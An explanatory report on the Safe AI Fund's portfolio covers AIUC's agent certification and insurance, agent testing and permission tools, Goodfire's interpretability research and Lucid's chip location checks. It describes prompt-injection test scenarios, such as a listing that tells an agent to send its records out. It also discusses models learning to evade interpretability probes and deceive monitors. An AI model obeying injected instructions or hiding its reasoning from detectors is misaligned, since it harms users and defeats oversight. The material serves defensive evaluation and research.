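# The Safe AI Fund's portfolio companies and what each builds

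## What is the Safe AI Fund, and which companies has it backed?

The Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund (SAIF, or the Safe AI Fund) is an American venture fund that takes small stakes in very young companies working on AI safety and security. "AI safety" is a loose label that covers both alignment, the effort to make advanced AI systems pursue what people intend, and far more ordinary work, such as stopping fraudsters who clone a banker's voice. Geoff Ralston launched the fund in April 2025 to back for-profit companies anywhere in that range.

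Ralston became a partner at the startup accelerator Y Combinator in 2011 and was its president from early 2019 until the end of 2022, according to *Geoff Ralston*, a profile on the site of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Earlier he helped build Yahoo! Mail, served as Yahoo!'s chief product officer and ran Lala Media, which Apple bought in 2009. Accelerators give new companies a little money and a few months of coaching in return for shares, and the new fund does much the same on a smaller scale.

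Ralston, in *Accelerating Safely*, the post that announced the fund, gave six examples of what he hoped founders would build:

- products that dramatically improve information security;
- ways for consumers to spot disinformation;
- tools for better alignment of advanced models, or for interpretability, which is research into what the internal workings of a model represent and do;
- forecasting tools that outperform any human;
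- early warning of biological threats and new pathogens;
- better negotiation tools for trade, treaties and the like.

These six examples did not limit the fund, which the post also described as "open on domain". Only the alignment and interpretability tools concern how AI models themselves work. The others would make people and institutions harder to attack or deceive, or better at making decisions, whether or not an AI system causes the problem. In *Former YC President, Geoff Ralston, Launches Fund for "Safe AI" Startups*, an article on the launch, McKay also listed governance and compliance tools. These are not among the six examples, but several of the companies below sell them.

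The fund will not invest in fully autonomous weapons, according to *SAIF (Safe AI Fund)*, its entry in Superscout's investor directory. When the fund launched, the startup newsletter Slidebean described a wider ban that also covered technology that enables bioweapons, with an exception for products meant to stop such weapons.

### What $100,000 buys

Each company receives $100,000 on a SAFE ("simple agreement for future equity") with a valuation cap of $10 million. Under a SAFE, the investor pays now and gets shares only when the company next sells stock at a fixed price, usually in its seed round, the first substantial sale of shares to investors. The cap is the highest company value used to convert the money into shares, so if the company is valued above the cap in that round, the early investor still gets a lower price per share than the new investors.

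The size of the fund's stake depends on whether the $10 million cap is pre-money or post-money, which the launch coverage left out. Superscout's entry and Granted, a search service for grants, both describe it as post-money, meaning that the $10 million includes whatever the company has raised on SAFEs. The fund's $100,000 would then give it 1%. If the company later sells 20% of its shares in a seed round, every earlier holder's stake shrinks by a fifth, and the fund's 1% becomes 0.8%. Any new shares set aside for employees in the same round would reduce it a little more. With a pre-money cap, the fund would start slightly below 1%, and each further SAFE the company signed would reduce its share again.

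Suppose the seed investors value the company at $20 million before investing, then pay $5 million for their 20%. The company is now worth $25 million, and the fund's 0.8% is worth $200,000, twice what the fund paid. If the seed investors instead value the company at $5 million before investing, the cap has no effect because the fund's money converts at that lower price. The fund gets 2% of the company, which falls to 1.6% after the new investors take their 20%.

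These positions are small, so the fund, like most early-stage investors, needs a few companies to grow very large. Superscout and Granted both put the portfolio at more than 25 companies, and 25 investments on the standard terms come to $2.5 million. For a 0.8% stake in one company to return that sum, the company would have to reach a value of about $312 million, or more if later rounds diluted the stake further.

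Besides money, each company gets weekly office hours with Ralston, who helps its founders set priorities, find customers and raise a seed round. *Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund*, a notice on a careers and funding board of the effective altruism movement, also lists introductions to AI-focused venture firms, institutional investors and corporate partners. McKay reported that Ralston also coaches founders on their applications to Y Combinator, and saw the package as a stepping stone to an accelerator or a seed round. That seems right, because a company that needs years of laboratory work before it has anything to sell would not get far on $100,000.

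At the launch, Ralston declined to disclose the fund's size, its backers or how many investments he planned. Private Equity International's *Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund*, another directory entry, places the office in Mountain View and lists Michael Ralston and Nick Ralston as partners.

### The argument for making safety profitable

In late 2025, Ralston explained the reasoning behind the fund in *How profits can drive AI safety*. He complains that parts of Silicon Valley treat "safety" as a dirty word and dismiss anyone who uses it as an opponent of progress. He proposes making safety profitable instead of arguing with them, and writes that safety will not scale "through philanthropy or regulation alone". People and firms adopt a risky technology only once they trust it, he argues, so companies that make AI trustworthy have something to sell and investors will fund them for the returns.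 He expects the wide adoption that AI enthusiasts want to follow as a side effect.

He draws comparisons with aviation and cybersecurity. An estimated five billion passengers boarded aircraft in the previous year with little thought of the danger, because decades of careful work had made flying routine. Cybersecurity, which he considers the closer parallel, is a $300 billion industry that helps online business grow, because customers will not use systems they believe to be insecure.

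The aviation example supports a link between safety and trust better than one between safety and profit, because governments license aircraft and pilots and investigate crashes, and airlines cannot opt out. Cybersecurity is closer to what Ralston has in mind, since companies buy much of it to avoid their own losses. But the $300 billion cybersecurity industry serves those who can pay. Neuberger (2026), in *Introducing Securing America's Infrastructure Foundation*, describes ransomware that shuts down a county's emergency dispatch, and rural hospitals that pay six-figure ransoms because a week without patient care would cost more. Anne Neuberger, a former White House adviser on cybersecurity, set up a nonprofit to help such institutions because they rarely have the budget or staff to defend themselves.

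A bank will pay to keep fraudsters out of its own accounts, but nobody has the same reason to pay to prevent a disaster that would mostly harm strangers. The worst outcomes people fear from AI are of that kind. Ralston concedes that purely profit-driven solutions are unlikely to deal with existential threats from misaligned systems, authoritarian rule entrenched by surveillance, or the social breakdown that could follow once people no longer agree on what is real. Those problems need public investment, international cooperation and sustained research. His claim, which is narrower than the article's title suggests, is that profit can spread the kinds of safety that customers want for themselves.

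His doubts that philanthropy can scale may also need revising. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that the nonprofit Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, and estimates the next wave of such funding at $40 billion a year. That wave depends on the stock-market listings of two AI companies, so this money for safety would also come from the industry's commercial success.

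Another objection is that even if safety can make money, an investor who cares about safety may add little, because somebody else would probably have funded a product that was going to sell. After Seldon Labs, an accelerator for AI safety startups, listed the companies in its first San Francisco group, Charbel-Raphael Segerie publicly asked it on the charitable funding site Manifund what had happened that would not have happened without Seldon. One of those companies was Lucid Computing, which Ralston's fund has also backed.

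Esben Kran, replying for Seldon, claimed credit for the successful funding round of another company in the group, Workshop Labs, and said Workshop Labs had independently reported the same. Kran also said Seldon had helped turn startups into public benefit corporations, a legal form that commits a company to a social purpose alongside profit. Kran ranked a "predatory" investor whom Seldon had blocked as the biggest risk averted, one who might have had a 40% chance of destroying a company's mission within two years.

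The 40% is Kran's own guess, and nobody can check it. Still, the reply improves the argument. A founder can easily replace cash, but may lose control of what the company is for by taking it from the wrong person. On this view, a sympathetic early investor helps mainly by advising the founder on which investors to accept next. A fund with a 1% stake cannot outvote anybody, so if Ralston's fund makes this kind of difference, it will be through its office hours and introductions.

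Safety startups also need a product that enough customers want, known in the startup world as "product-market fit". The notes to Metacast's *Stop What Could Go Wrong and Build a Safer AI Future* (2025), a podcast interview with Ralston, include a passage on why.

### The companies on record

Many of the companies work on AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks with little step-by-step human direction. For example, an agent might find a customer's file, issue a refund and email the customer. A chatbot that only drafts the email would not count. Mission Control AI (2026), a San Francisco company in the table below, sells what it calls "synthetic workers", which open programs, pull data out of old systems and make decisions much as an office worker would.

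The best evidence for any of the investments is the founder's own statement, in Ralston's late-2025 article, that the fund has invested in Lucid Computing, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) and Chimera Cybersecurity. Everything else in the table comes from investor directories. Another profile, by Superscout, lists eight companies, and Fundable's *Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund* lists only Glacis.

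| Company | What it builds | Who reports the investment |
|---|---|---|
| Lucid Computing | Cryptographic assurance of where in the world an AI model is running | Ralston |
| AIUC | Insurance standards for AI agents | Ralston |
| Chimera Cybersecurity | AI-based defence of small businesses against digital attacks | Ralston; Superscout |
| AgentHub | Simulations for testing and evaluating AI agents | Superscout |
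| Archia | AI agents marketed as trustworthy | Superscout |
| Astha AI | A "zero-trust" platform for AI agents, under which every request is checked, whoever makes it | Superscout |
| Goodfire | Interpretability research | Superscout |
| Mission Control AI | Synthetic workers and tools for governing them | Superscout |
| NewsGuard | Assessments of how reliable information is | Superscout |
| SureMark | Protection against deepfakes, meaning faked voices and video | Superscout |
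| Glacis | Software that runs a customer's AI safety controls and proves that they ran | Fundable |

Superscout's list gives no dates, amounts or sources, but some evidence supports it. It includes Chimera, which Ralston confirms, and it fits some of his vaguer remarks. Besides the three companies he named, he mentioned others working on biothreats, identity assurance, fact verification and data centre security. NewsGuard would fit "fact verification", and SureMark would fit "identity assurance". SureMark Digital (2025) announced a cryptographic system that lets wealth managers and their clients confirm whom they are talking to. None of the eleven companies obviously fits "biothreats", so at least one investment probably hasn't been publicly named.

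However, the directories get other things wrong or contradict each other. Superscout dates the fund's founding to 2024, though Ralston launched it in April 2025. Its profile with the list of companies also describes the fund as typically leading investment rounds, which would mean setting the terms and usually putting in the most money. That is hard to reconcile with $100,000 cheques, and Fundable counts no rounds led by the fund. The two directories' lists also have no companies in common.

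The companies themselves have offered little confirmation. Archia, Astha AI, Chimera, Mission Control AI and SureMark do not appear to have named the fund as an investor in any announcement, and GLACIS does not mention it in a pitch to seed investors for $2 million. These omissions prove little, because startups often leave their smallest investors out of press releases. But the lack of confirmation means that the eight companies Ralston has not confirmed are only probable members of the portfolio.

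The case for including FutureSearch in the portfolio is weak, although it builds the sort of AI forecasting tools Ralston asked for. Exa's *How Much Did FutureSearch Raise?* dates the company's $5.79 million seed round to December 2024, four months before the fund's launch, and lists Metaplanet Holdings and Polaris Ventures among the key investors. FutureSearch (2025) mentioned a seed round it had not yet announced but named no investors.

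If the directories are right that the fund has backed more than 25 companies, the table is missing at least fifteen, more than half the portfolio. Any pattern among the eleven companies listed may therefore partly reflect which companies attract publicity.

The fund's initials also cause confusion, because other organizations go by SAIF. These include Neuberger's foundation and the Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit that runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety (*Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI*, 2025). An older Asian investment firm, also called SAIF, is the most likely source of false portfolio entries. For example, Private Equity International links Ralston's fund to a news story about a $70 million round for Tantan, a Chinese dating app, in which the Asian firm took part.

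## How do portfolio companies test, insure and govern AI agents?

A business that lets an AI agent issue refunds risks refunding the wrong people. A developer can correct a model's mistake by retraining it, as the auditing firm Schellman points out, but an agent's wrong action may already have set off processes in other systems. Five of the eleven companies on record sell to businesses concerned about such errors. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) certifies agents and arranges insurance for them. AgentHub builds simulations for testing agents, Astha AI sells a platform for controlling their access, and Archia and Mission Control AI sell their own agents.

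AIUC is by far the best documented of these companies. It emerged in July 2025 with a $15 million seed round, according to *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025). Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, had been the first product hire at the AI company Anthropic, and another founder, Rajiv Dattani, had been chief operating officer of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026) puts the money raised at $40 million, citing a podcast interview with Kvist, but leaves unclear whether that is a new round or a running total.

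Nat Friedman led AIUC's seed round. While running the software company GitHub, he saw customers hesitate over its AI coding assistant, and he then spent a couple of years looking for an AI insurance startup to back. AIUC would probably have found investors without Ralston's $100,000, so it is a weak example of the fund's money making a difference.

Kvist argues for the business by analogy with car insurance. Drivers pay less if their cars have airbags, so carmakers have a reason to fit them. If insurers charge less to cover an agent that does well in tests, its vendor has a reason to fix the faults the tests expose. Kvist told Goldman that regulation is hard to get right and that AI companies are already retreating from voluntary promises, and presented insurance as an alternative to both.

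### How an agent gets its certificate

A certification is a statement by an outside body that a product met a written standard when it was examined. AIUC wrote its own standard, AIUC-1, because existing ones barely cover what agents do. SOC 2, the report that American software companies most often show to business customers, covers how a company protects its systems and data. ISO 42001, an international standard, covers how an organization manages AI. A company could satisfy both and still sell an agent that gives one customer's address to another.

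AIUC-1 has 51 requirements, which vendors meet through 130 more specific controls, according to Limebear's *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, a guide from the voice AI company ElevenLabs. The requirements fall into six domains. Half of the controls are mandatory, and the other 65 depend on what the agent does. For example, a voice agent faces requirements that a text-only one does not. AIUC can revise the standard every quarter, so these counts may change.

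| Domain | What can go wrong | Examples of what the standard requires |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | The agent leaks personal data or trade secrets | Limits on the data it can reach; barriers between customers' records |
| Security | Attackers take control of the agent or misuse its tools | Attack tests by an outside party; controls on user access |
| Safety | The agent deceives people, offends them or gives risky advice | Tests before release; human review of high-risk outputs |
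| Reliability | The agent invents facts or misuses business software | Safeguards and outside tests for both faults |
| Accountability | Nobody knows who should act after a failure | Failure plans; activity logs; telling users that they are talking to an AI |
| Society | Someone uses the agent for cyberattacks or to cause a catastrophe | Guardrails against both kinds of misuse |

Immobiliare.it, Italy's largest property website, put one agent through this process. The agent, which Immobiliare.it built on ElevenLabs' platform, answers questions about properties by voice at any hour. The process starts with a gap assessment, which establishes what the agent can do and which safeguards it has and lacks. The vendor chooses the agent and signs a contract at this stage, then fixes the gaps.

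Next, AIUC red-teams the live system, which means deliberately trying to make it fail. A tester might pose as a landlord and ask the property agent for the phone numbers of everyone who had enquired about a flat. Another common attack is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read. A property listing could contain an instruction to send the agent's records to an outside address, and the tester would check whether the agent followed it. AIUC bases its scenarios on real failures of AI systems.

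Finally, an auditor reviews the test results, the vendor's policies and its technical evidence. An agent that passes gets a certificate valid for 12 months. To keep it, the vendor must have the technical tests repeated at least every three months, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a glossary entry by Fin, which sells customer service agents.

Limebear says the process usually takes four to eight weeks. Immobiliare.it finished in four, and its engineers spent less than two hours configuring the tests. ElevenLabs attributes the speed to safeguards already in its platform, which it says meet up to 75% of the requirements before a customer starts. That is plausible, since many agents can share the same filters and logs, but it also means that a customer's effort is a poor guide to how thoroughly its own agent was examined.

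### The first policy for voice agents

ElevenLabs was the first company to take out insurance backed by an AIUC-1 certificate for AI voice agents. The policy covers financial losses from data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that an AI system presents as fact), according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026). The digest accompanied an interview with Kvist on 24 February 2026. ElevenLabs must have earned its certificate by then, because the policy depends on it.

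ElevenLabs announced that its agents went through 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories, "confirming their robustness for enterprise deployment". The announcement gives no pass rates, though they should exist, because Limebear says the process produces pass and fail rates for each category. Without them, readers can't tell how well the agents performed, only how extensively AIUC tested them.

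Even if the agents passed all 5,835 tests, and the tests were a random sample of the attacks they will meet, the upper bound on their true failure rate at 95% confidence would be about 1 in 1,900. If the tests were split evenly, each category would have about 417, and the upper bound for any one category would be about 1 in 140. Real attackers do not choose at random. They keep trying variations until one works, and then reuse it. ElevenLabs counts more than three million voice agents on its platform, so even a rare fault could produce many failures.

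The announcement also omits the policy's price, limit and exclusions. Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* reports that AIUC's policies cover up to $50 million. According to Neely, AIUC's premise is that a $20 coding agent could do $200 million of damage. If that happened, a $50 million policy would leave the vendor or its victims to bear the other $150 million.

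By its own figures, ElevenLabs already had millions of agents in use when it was becoming the first company to insure its agents. This suggests that companies can deploy agents without insurance, contrary to Neely's claim that "An uninsurable agent is an undeployable one." AIUC-1 is voluntary, and businesses run agents without it. Neely's claim could still come true if large customers began to demand insurance, much as many now ask their software suppliers for a SOC 2 report.

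### Who checks AIUC?

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Lenny Zeltser, a security executive who has long written about compliance certificates, criticizes the standard for not defining "AI agent", which lets the vendor decide which products to submit and which tools and data flows the examination includes. A company could certify a modest agent that answers questions and display the badge beside a more powerful one that moves money. ElevenLabs' offer to customers shows how easily a buyer could misread a certificate. Its platform gives a customer's agent a head start toward certification, but the agent still needs its own certificate.

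Vendors also choose their auditors, so an auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason not to look too hard. Zeltser notes that promises of "fast and easy" audits have already damaged trust in SOC 2 reports. This problem may grow as AIUC-1 succeeds and more auditors are accredited. Schellman was the first, and Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm, announced its full accreditation in November 2026. Having more auditors shortens queues but also gives vendors more chances to shop around for a lenient one. However, AIUC runs the attack tests itself, so a lenient auditor cannot skip them.

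Zeltser's most serious objection is to AIUC's combination of roles. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes available. Each certificate creates a potential insurance customer, so AIUC has a commercial reason to want agents to pass. Limebear, in ElevenLabs' guide, gives the auditor more power than Zeltser does, writing that the auditor decides whether to issue the certificate. If so, someone outside AIUC would make that important decision, but it would still be a firm that AIUC accredits and the vendor selects.

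Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings gradually rose. According to TBPN Digest, AIUC modelled its standard partly on the ratings of Moody's, one of those agencies.

AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business discourages lenient certification, because AIUC would bear losses caused by the agents it certifies. The rating agencies did not have to repay investors when highly rated bonds failed. If AIUC does pay when it wrongly certifies an agent, it has an incentive to be strict that the rating agencies lacked.

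The strength of this reply depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears. Traditional insurers back the ElevenLabs policy, and GRC Engineer's *AIUC-1* (2026), a podcast episode with Dattani, describes the insurance as running through Lloyd's of London, a market where groups of insurers take on unusual risks. Firms that design and sell policies for other insurers often earn a commission while those insurers pay the claims. On a $5 million claim, AIUC would lose $500,000 if it kept a tenth of the risk, and nothing directly if it worked for commission alone. The insurers behind it would still have good reason to check its tests, and could stop working with it after a run of bad losses. But that pressure would come from the insurers, perhaps only years after AIUC had earned its money from the certificates.

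AIUC could settle much of this by publishing claims data: how many certified agents it insures, how many claims customers make, how many the insurers pay or reject, and what went wrong each time. Matching those causes to the test categories would show whether agents that do badly on data leakage tests, for example, later leak more data. AIUC should also publish its own share of the losses and the policy exclusions, because a policy that excludes the most likely failures would produce few paid claims however bad the agents were.

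The hardest part would be comparing certified agents fairly with uncertified ones, because careful vendors are probably more likely to seek a certificate. The comparison would also need a lot of data. Suppose one uncertified agent in a hundred causes a loss each year, and certification halves that rate. A year's records on 1,000 agents of each kind would show about ten losses against five, a gap that could easily be chance. With 2,400 of each, the expected losses would be 24 and 12, and chance alone would produce a gap that wide only about one time in twenty. Even ElevenLabs' millions of agents would provide less evidence than the same number of independent agents, because they share much of the same software and one successful attack could work on many of them at once.

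Vendors also help develop AIUC-1. ElevenLabs, a "Technical Contributor" to the standard, helps shape its requirements for voice agents. When the accounting firm KPMG had one of its own agents certified, it announced it would also join a consortium of more than 250 security leaders from large companies who help develop the standard. Voice companies know more than most people about how voice agents fail, so their advice is useful. But Kvist defended independent testing to Goldman by pointing out that Toyota does not run the crash tests on its own cars, and that comparison is weaker when vendors help write the tests they take.

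Two established organizations have nevertheless given the certificate some standing. In July 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance began letting certified companies show an AIUC-1 mark in its public register of security controls (Lagonsin, *Cloud Security Alliance adds AIUC-1 to STAR Registry*, 2026). In October, AIUC and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which governs SOC 2, launched an assurance service that combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). The partners describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026).

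The AICPA's involvement partly addresses Zeltser's complaint that AIUC-1 rests on AIUC's own authority. But AIUC still has an interest in selling insurance, so "independent" is an overstatement.

For now, Zeltser seems right to advise buyers to treat a certificate as useful evidence that someone tested agent-specific controls, and then to ask which agent, tools, model versions and data the audit covered. Zeltser also suggests asking for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

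The system is weakest on the largest dangers. The society domain covers catastrophic misuse, but Zeltser warns that a vendor can satisfy some of the safety and society requirements with documents alone. Insurance adds little pressure to prevent such disasters. An insurer with a $50 million limit pays the same amount whether the damage is $60 million or $60 billion, so its premium gives the vendor no reason to guard against the larger disaster. Cognitive Revolution titled its interview with Kvist and Dattani *Underwriting Superintelligence*, which suggests protection against AI far beyond human ability, but the ElevenLabs policy deals with wrong answers and leaked data, harms that customers already pay to avoid.

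### Simulations, permissions and synthetic workers

A vendor preparing for AIUC-1 has to test its agent before release, limit the data the agent can reach and keep a log of what it does. Other portfolio companies sell products for this kind of work, but there is much less public evidence about them. Superscout's directory lists little more than a product type for AgentHub, Astha AI and Archia.

AgentHub's natural customers are the teams that build agents. In a typical simulation, the developer gives the agent a copy of a business's software filled with invented records. A program simulates the customers, and the developer compares what the agent did with what it should have done. For a refund agent, the developer might check whether the right customer got the right amount and no other account changed. The developer can repeat the test after each change to the agent without risking real money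 or data.

The main weakness of such tests is that invented customers may behave more sensibly than real ones. The most useful evidence for AgentHub would be a comparison of agents' scores in its simulations with their failures after release, which would prove much more than a long list of scenarios.

Astha AI calls its platform "zero-trust", which amounts to a promise to check every request an agent makes. Under older approaches, a program that had logged in to a company's network could often reach far more than it needed. A zero-trust system might allow an agent only to read one order and refund up to $50 on it, for the next ten minutes. If a malicious email then persuaded the agent to try to copy the whole customer list, the system would refuse the request.

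This approach has an advantage over training agents to resist manipulation, because it limits the damage even when the manipulation works. It does not prevent mistakes within the permitted range, such as a $40 refund that the customer did not deserve. Someone also has to set the permissions, and if they are too tight, the agent cannot do its job and busy staff may loosen them until they protect very little. The "zero-trust" label does not show how Astha AI handles this trade-off, and there are no public test results or named customers that would.

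Archia's claim that its agents are "trustworthy" is even harder to assess. It means little unless the company explains what its agents do differently, for example whether they ask a person before spending money or refuse tasks outside a set list.

Mission Control AI sells synthetic workers to businesses that want office work done with fewer people. It also sells tools for governing these workers, which means deciding what an agent may do alone, recording its actions, sending doubtful cases to a person and being able to stop it. These tools matter most where the workers make decisions, because a wrong decision recorded in an old database may go unnoticed for months.

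Mission Control AI also has a milder version of AIUC's conflict of interest, because it profits from selling AI workers and supplies the tools that would reveal their mistakes. A customer could reduce this conflict by keeping its own copy of the activity records and having someone outside Mission Control AI review a sample of the workers' decisions.

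## How do portfolio companies show what happens inside models and data centres?

An activity log can show that an agent issued a refund, but not what inside the model led to it. The log also may not show which model ran, or in which country. Goodfire studies what happens inside models, Lucid Computing produces evidence about the machines that run them, and Glacis keeps signed records of the safety checks on each AI decision. Ralston has mentioned data centre security, but none of the other companies on record fits that description.

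### Breaking a model's activity into features

Interpretability researchers start from a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes each word. Each stage of processing produces thousands of activations, and a single one rarely has a clear meaning. It might be high for French text, legal language and apologies. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns across many activations that correspond to one recognisable concept.

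A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that finds such patterns. It converts the activations, x, into a list of feature strengths, f, and then tries to rebuild the activations from that list:

f = ReLU(Ex + a)

x̂ = Df + c

Here x̂ is the rebuilt version of x. E and D are grids of numbers, and a and c are lists of constants, all of which the autoencoder learns during training. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so every feature is either off or on with some positive strength. Each column of D holds the pattern of activations for one feature, usually scaled to a length of 1. Training makes the following sum as small as possible:

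|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The squared term is the error in rebuilding the activations. The rest is a penalty on the total strength of the features, with a weight, λ, that the researcher chooses. The penalty pushes the autoencoder to use few features at a time, which is why the autoencoder is called "sparse".

Suppose a toy model has only two activations, and the autoencoder has learned three features: French (1, 0), legal language (0, 1) and apology (0.6, 0.8). If the activations are (3, 4), the autoencoder could rebuild them exactly as 3 parts French plus 4 parts legal language, a total strength of 7, or as 5 parts apology, a total of 5. The apology version has the smaller penalty because its total is lower. People or other AI models name each feature by looking at the texts that switch it on.

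Researchers can also change a feature and pass the result back to the model. Doubling the apology feature turns (3, 4) into (6, 8), and switching it off gives (0, 0). The later stages of the model then work from the altered numbers, so it might apologise more or stop apologising. Goodfire launched Ember, a product for this, in December 2024. According to Contrary Research, Ember lets users adjust features that Goodfire found in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* also describes features for backtracking, when a model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another.

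A feature that is active during an apology does not necessarily cause it. *Control Reinforcement Learning*, a paper on steering models, criticises existing autoencoder methods on this point and distinguishes features that merely activate from those that change a model's output when amplified. Adjusting a feature is therefore a useful test of its label. If amplifying the "apology" feature produces no extra apologies, either the label is wrong or the model makes little use of the feature. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, Goodfire's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, described the company's shift from sparse autoencoders towards methods that study the geometric shapes concepts form inside a model.

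### Using a model's activations to reduce hallucinations

A model's activations often contain signs that a claim is doubtful even when the model states it confidently. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts et al., 2026) used those signs to train Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model, to hallucinate less. The team detected the signs with probes instead of a sparse autoencoder. A probe is a small classifier trained on labelled examples to detect one chosen property in the activations.

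Gemma first answered questions from a set of about 20,000 on subjects such as biology, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable Google model, picked out the factual claims and checked them with web searches. The team used these labels to train one probe to locate claims and another to predict which were false. Whenever a probe flagged a claim as false, Gemma had to maintain, retract or correct it. Separate probes scored its retractions and corrections, and 360 steps of reinforcement learning made high-scoring ones more likely. The team multiplied each score by ratings for legibility and relevance, so gibberish would earn little even if a probe scored it highly.

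The complete system cut hallucinations by 58%. For every 100 false claims the original Gemma made, training alone removed 10. Inserting corrections into the answer while Gemma was still writing removed another 35, partly because later sentences no longer built on the mistakes. The retractions and corrections themselves removed a net 13 more.

Most of the improvement therefore depends on running the probes alongside the model and sampling 32 possible corrections for each flagged claim. The trained model by itself gives only the 10% reduction. Goodfire's post about the experiment, *Features as Rewards*, adds that inserting corrections produced a 24.9% reduction through this indirect effect even with the untrained Gemma.

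The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, against 63.6 before training, so it did not improve by saying less, although the figure fell to 59.1 with inserted corrections. Most benchmark scores barely changed, but the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2. The probes caught only 56% of the trained model's hallucinations, and the model failed to fix or properly retract 42% of those. Gemini both labelled the training data and graded the results, so the probes may have scored better by copying Gemini's mistakes. The team audited samples by hand to guard against this.

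The strongest argument for the method is its low cost. Prasad and colleagues estimated that scoring the first 300 training steps using Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000. The probes scored them for about $3,800, roughly a ninetieth as much, though Gemini still had to label the examples used to train the probes.

The main objection is that training against a detector can ruin the detector. If developers penalise a model whenever a probe finds a "bad thought", the model may learn to have the same thought in a form the probe can't detect. The model would then seem to have improved when it hadn't. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this "The Most Forbidden Technique" and questions whether Goodfire is managing the risk. The post responds to a broader Goodfire essay on guiding training through interpretability, but the objection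 also applies to the hallucination experiment.

Goodfire replies that its reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma, not those of the model being trained. The frozen copy processes the text that the model in training writes. Only that text affects the reward, so the model can't raise its reward by disguising its own activations. After training, the probes worked about as well on the new model's activations as on the original's, so there was no sign that it had learned to evade them.

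This is a good answer to the worry about disguised activations, but a model could still learn to write text that the frozen probes wrongly reward. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* reports a similar problem in robotics, where choosing a robot's actions by autoencoder features greatly raised internal rewards without making the robot more successful. The test was also mild, with only 360 training steps on one fairly small model, and Prasad and colleagues accept that further training might change the result. Hallucination is probably also an easier case than deliberate deception, where a model would benefit from avoiding detection.

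Goodfire also searches training data for the sources of bad model behaviour. In September 2026, the nonprofit AI laboratory Ai2 described how Goodfire had used Ai2's open training materials to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and test targeted fixes.

Goodfire raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion on 5 February 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026). Goodfire's announcement of the round, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, does not name Ralston's fund among the investors.

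OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times over the summer as staff tried to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside organisations that would evaluate its models and safeguards from inside the company. Goodfire has a financial reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, which has considered buying it, so its assessments need unusually clear disclosure of any continuing talks.

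### How to tell where a chip is

Goodfire's methods require access to a model's activations. A hospital that rents computing power usually has much less information, perhaps only a contract promising that its data will stay in the country. Lucid Computing, founded by Kristian Rönn and Greg Kollmer, wants to replace such promises with evidence. MATS's *Lucid Computing* describes the company's product as computing clusters that produce cryptographic evidence of where and how an AI job ran.

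Much of this evidence comes from attestation, in which a machine signs a statement about its own hardware or software. A chip that supports attestation holds a secret key, and its manufacturer vouches for the matching public key. The hardware computes a hash of the software it is running and signs the hash with the secret key. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The customer can check the signature and compare the hash with that of the approved software, without having to trust the data centre's staff.

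A signed statement about software doesn't reveal where the chip is, but the time a signal takes to reach it does set a limit. A server at a known location sends the chip a fresh random number and times the signed reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second. If the chip is d kilometres away and the round trip takes t seconds, the signal must cover 2d kilometres in that time, so:

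d ≤ 200,000 × t ÷ 2

A round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 km if the signal went through fibre. The chip is probably much closer, because network detours and processing use up some of the time. A cautious verifier might not assume fibre and instead use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 km a second, which raises the limit to 1,500 km.

A reply showing that a chip is within 1,000 km of Frankfurt would not prove that it is in Germany, because that circle also includes Paris and Warsaw. A reply within one millisecond would narrow the distance to 100 km, and servers in several cities could narrow the location further, because the chip must lie where all their circles overlap. Ruling out a distant country is easier, since a chip within 1,000 km of Frankfurt cannot be in Shanghai. Ruling out countries this way is useful to officials trying to stop the smuggling of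 advanced AI chips.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, considers delay measurements the most promising way to check chip locations. Its *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Lucid contributes to Sovereignty Certificates, a related open industry standard that uses physical limits of this kind to prove which jurisdiction a processor is in.

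A fast reply proves only that some machine nearby answered, which could be an ordinary computer replying in place of a chip that has gone abroad. The signature ties the reply to a particular chip, but only while the chip's key remains secret, and someone with physical access may be able to extract the key. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes identifying chips by fingerprints of the hardware itself instead of by stored keys.

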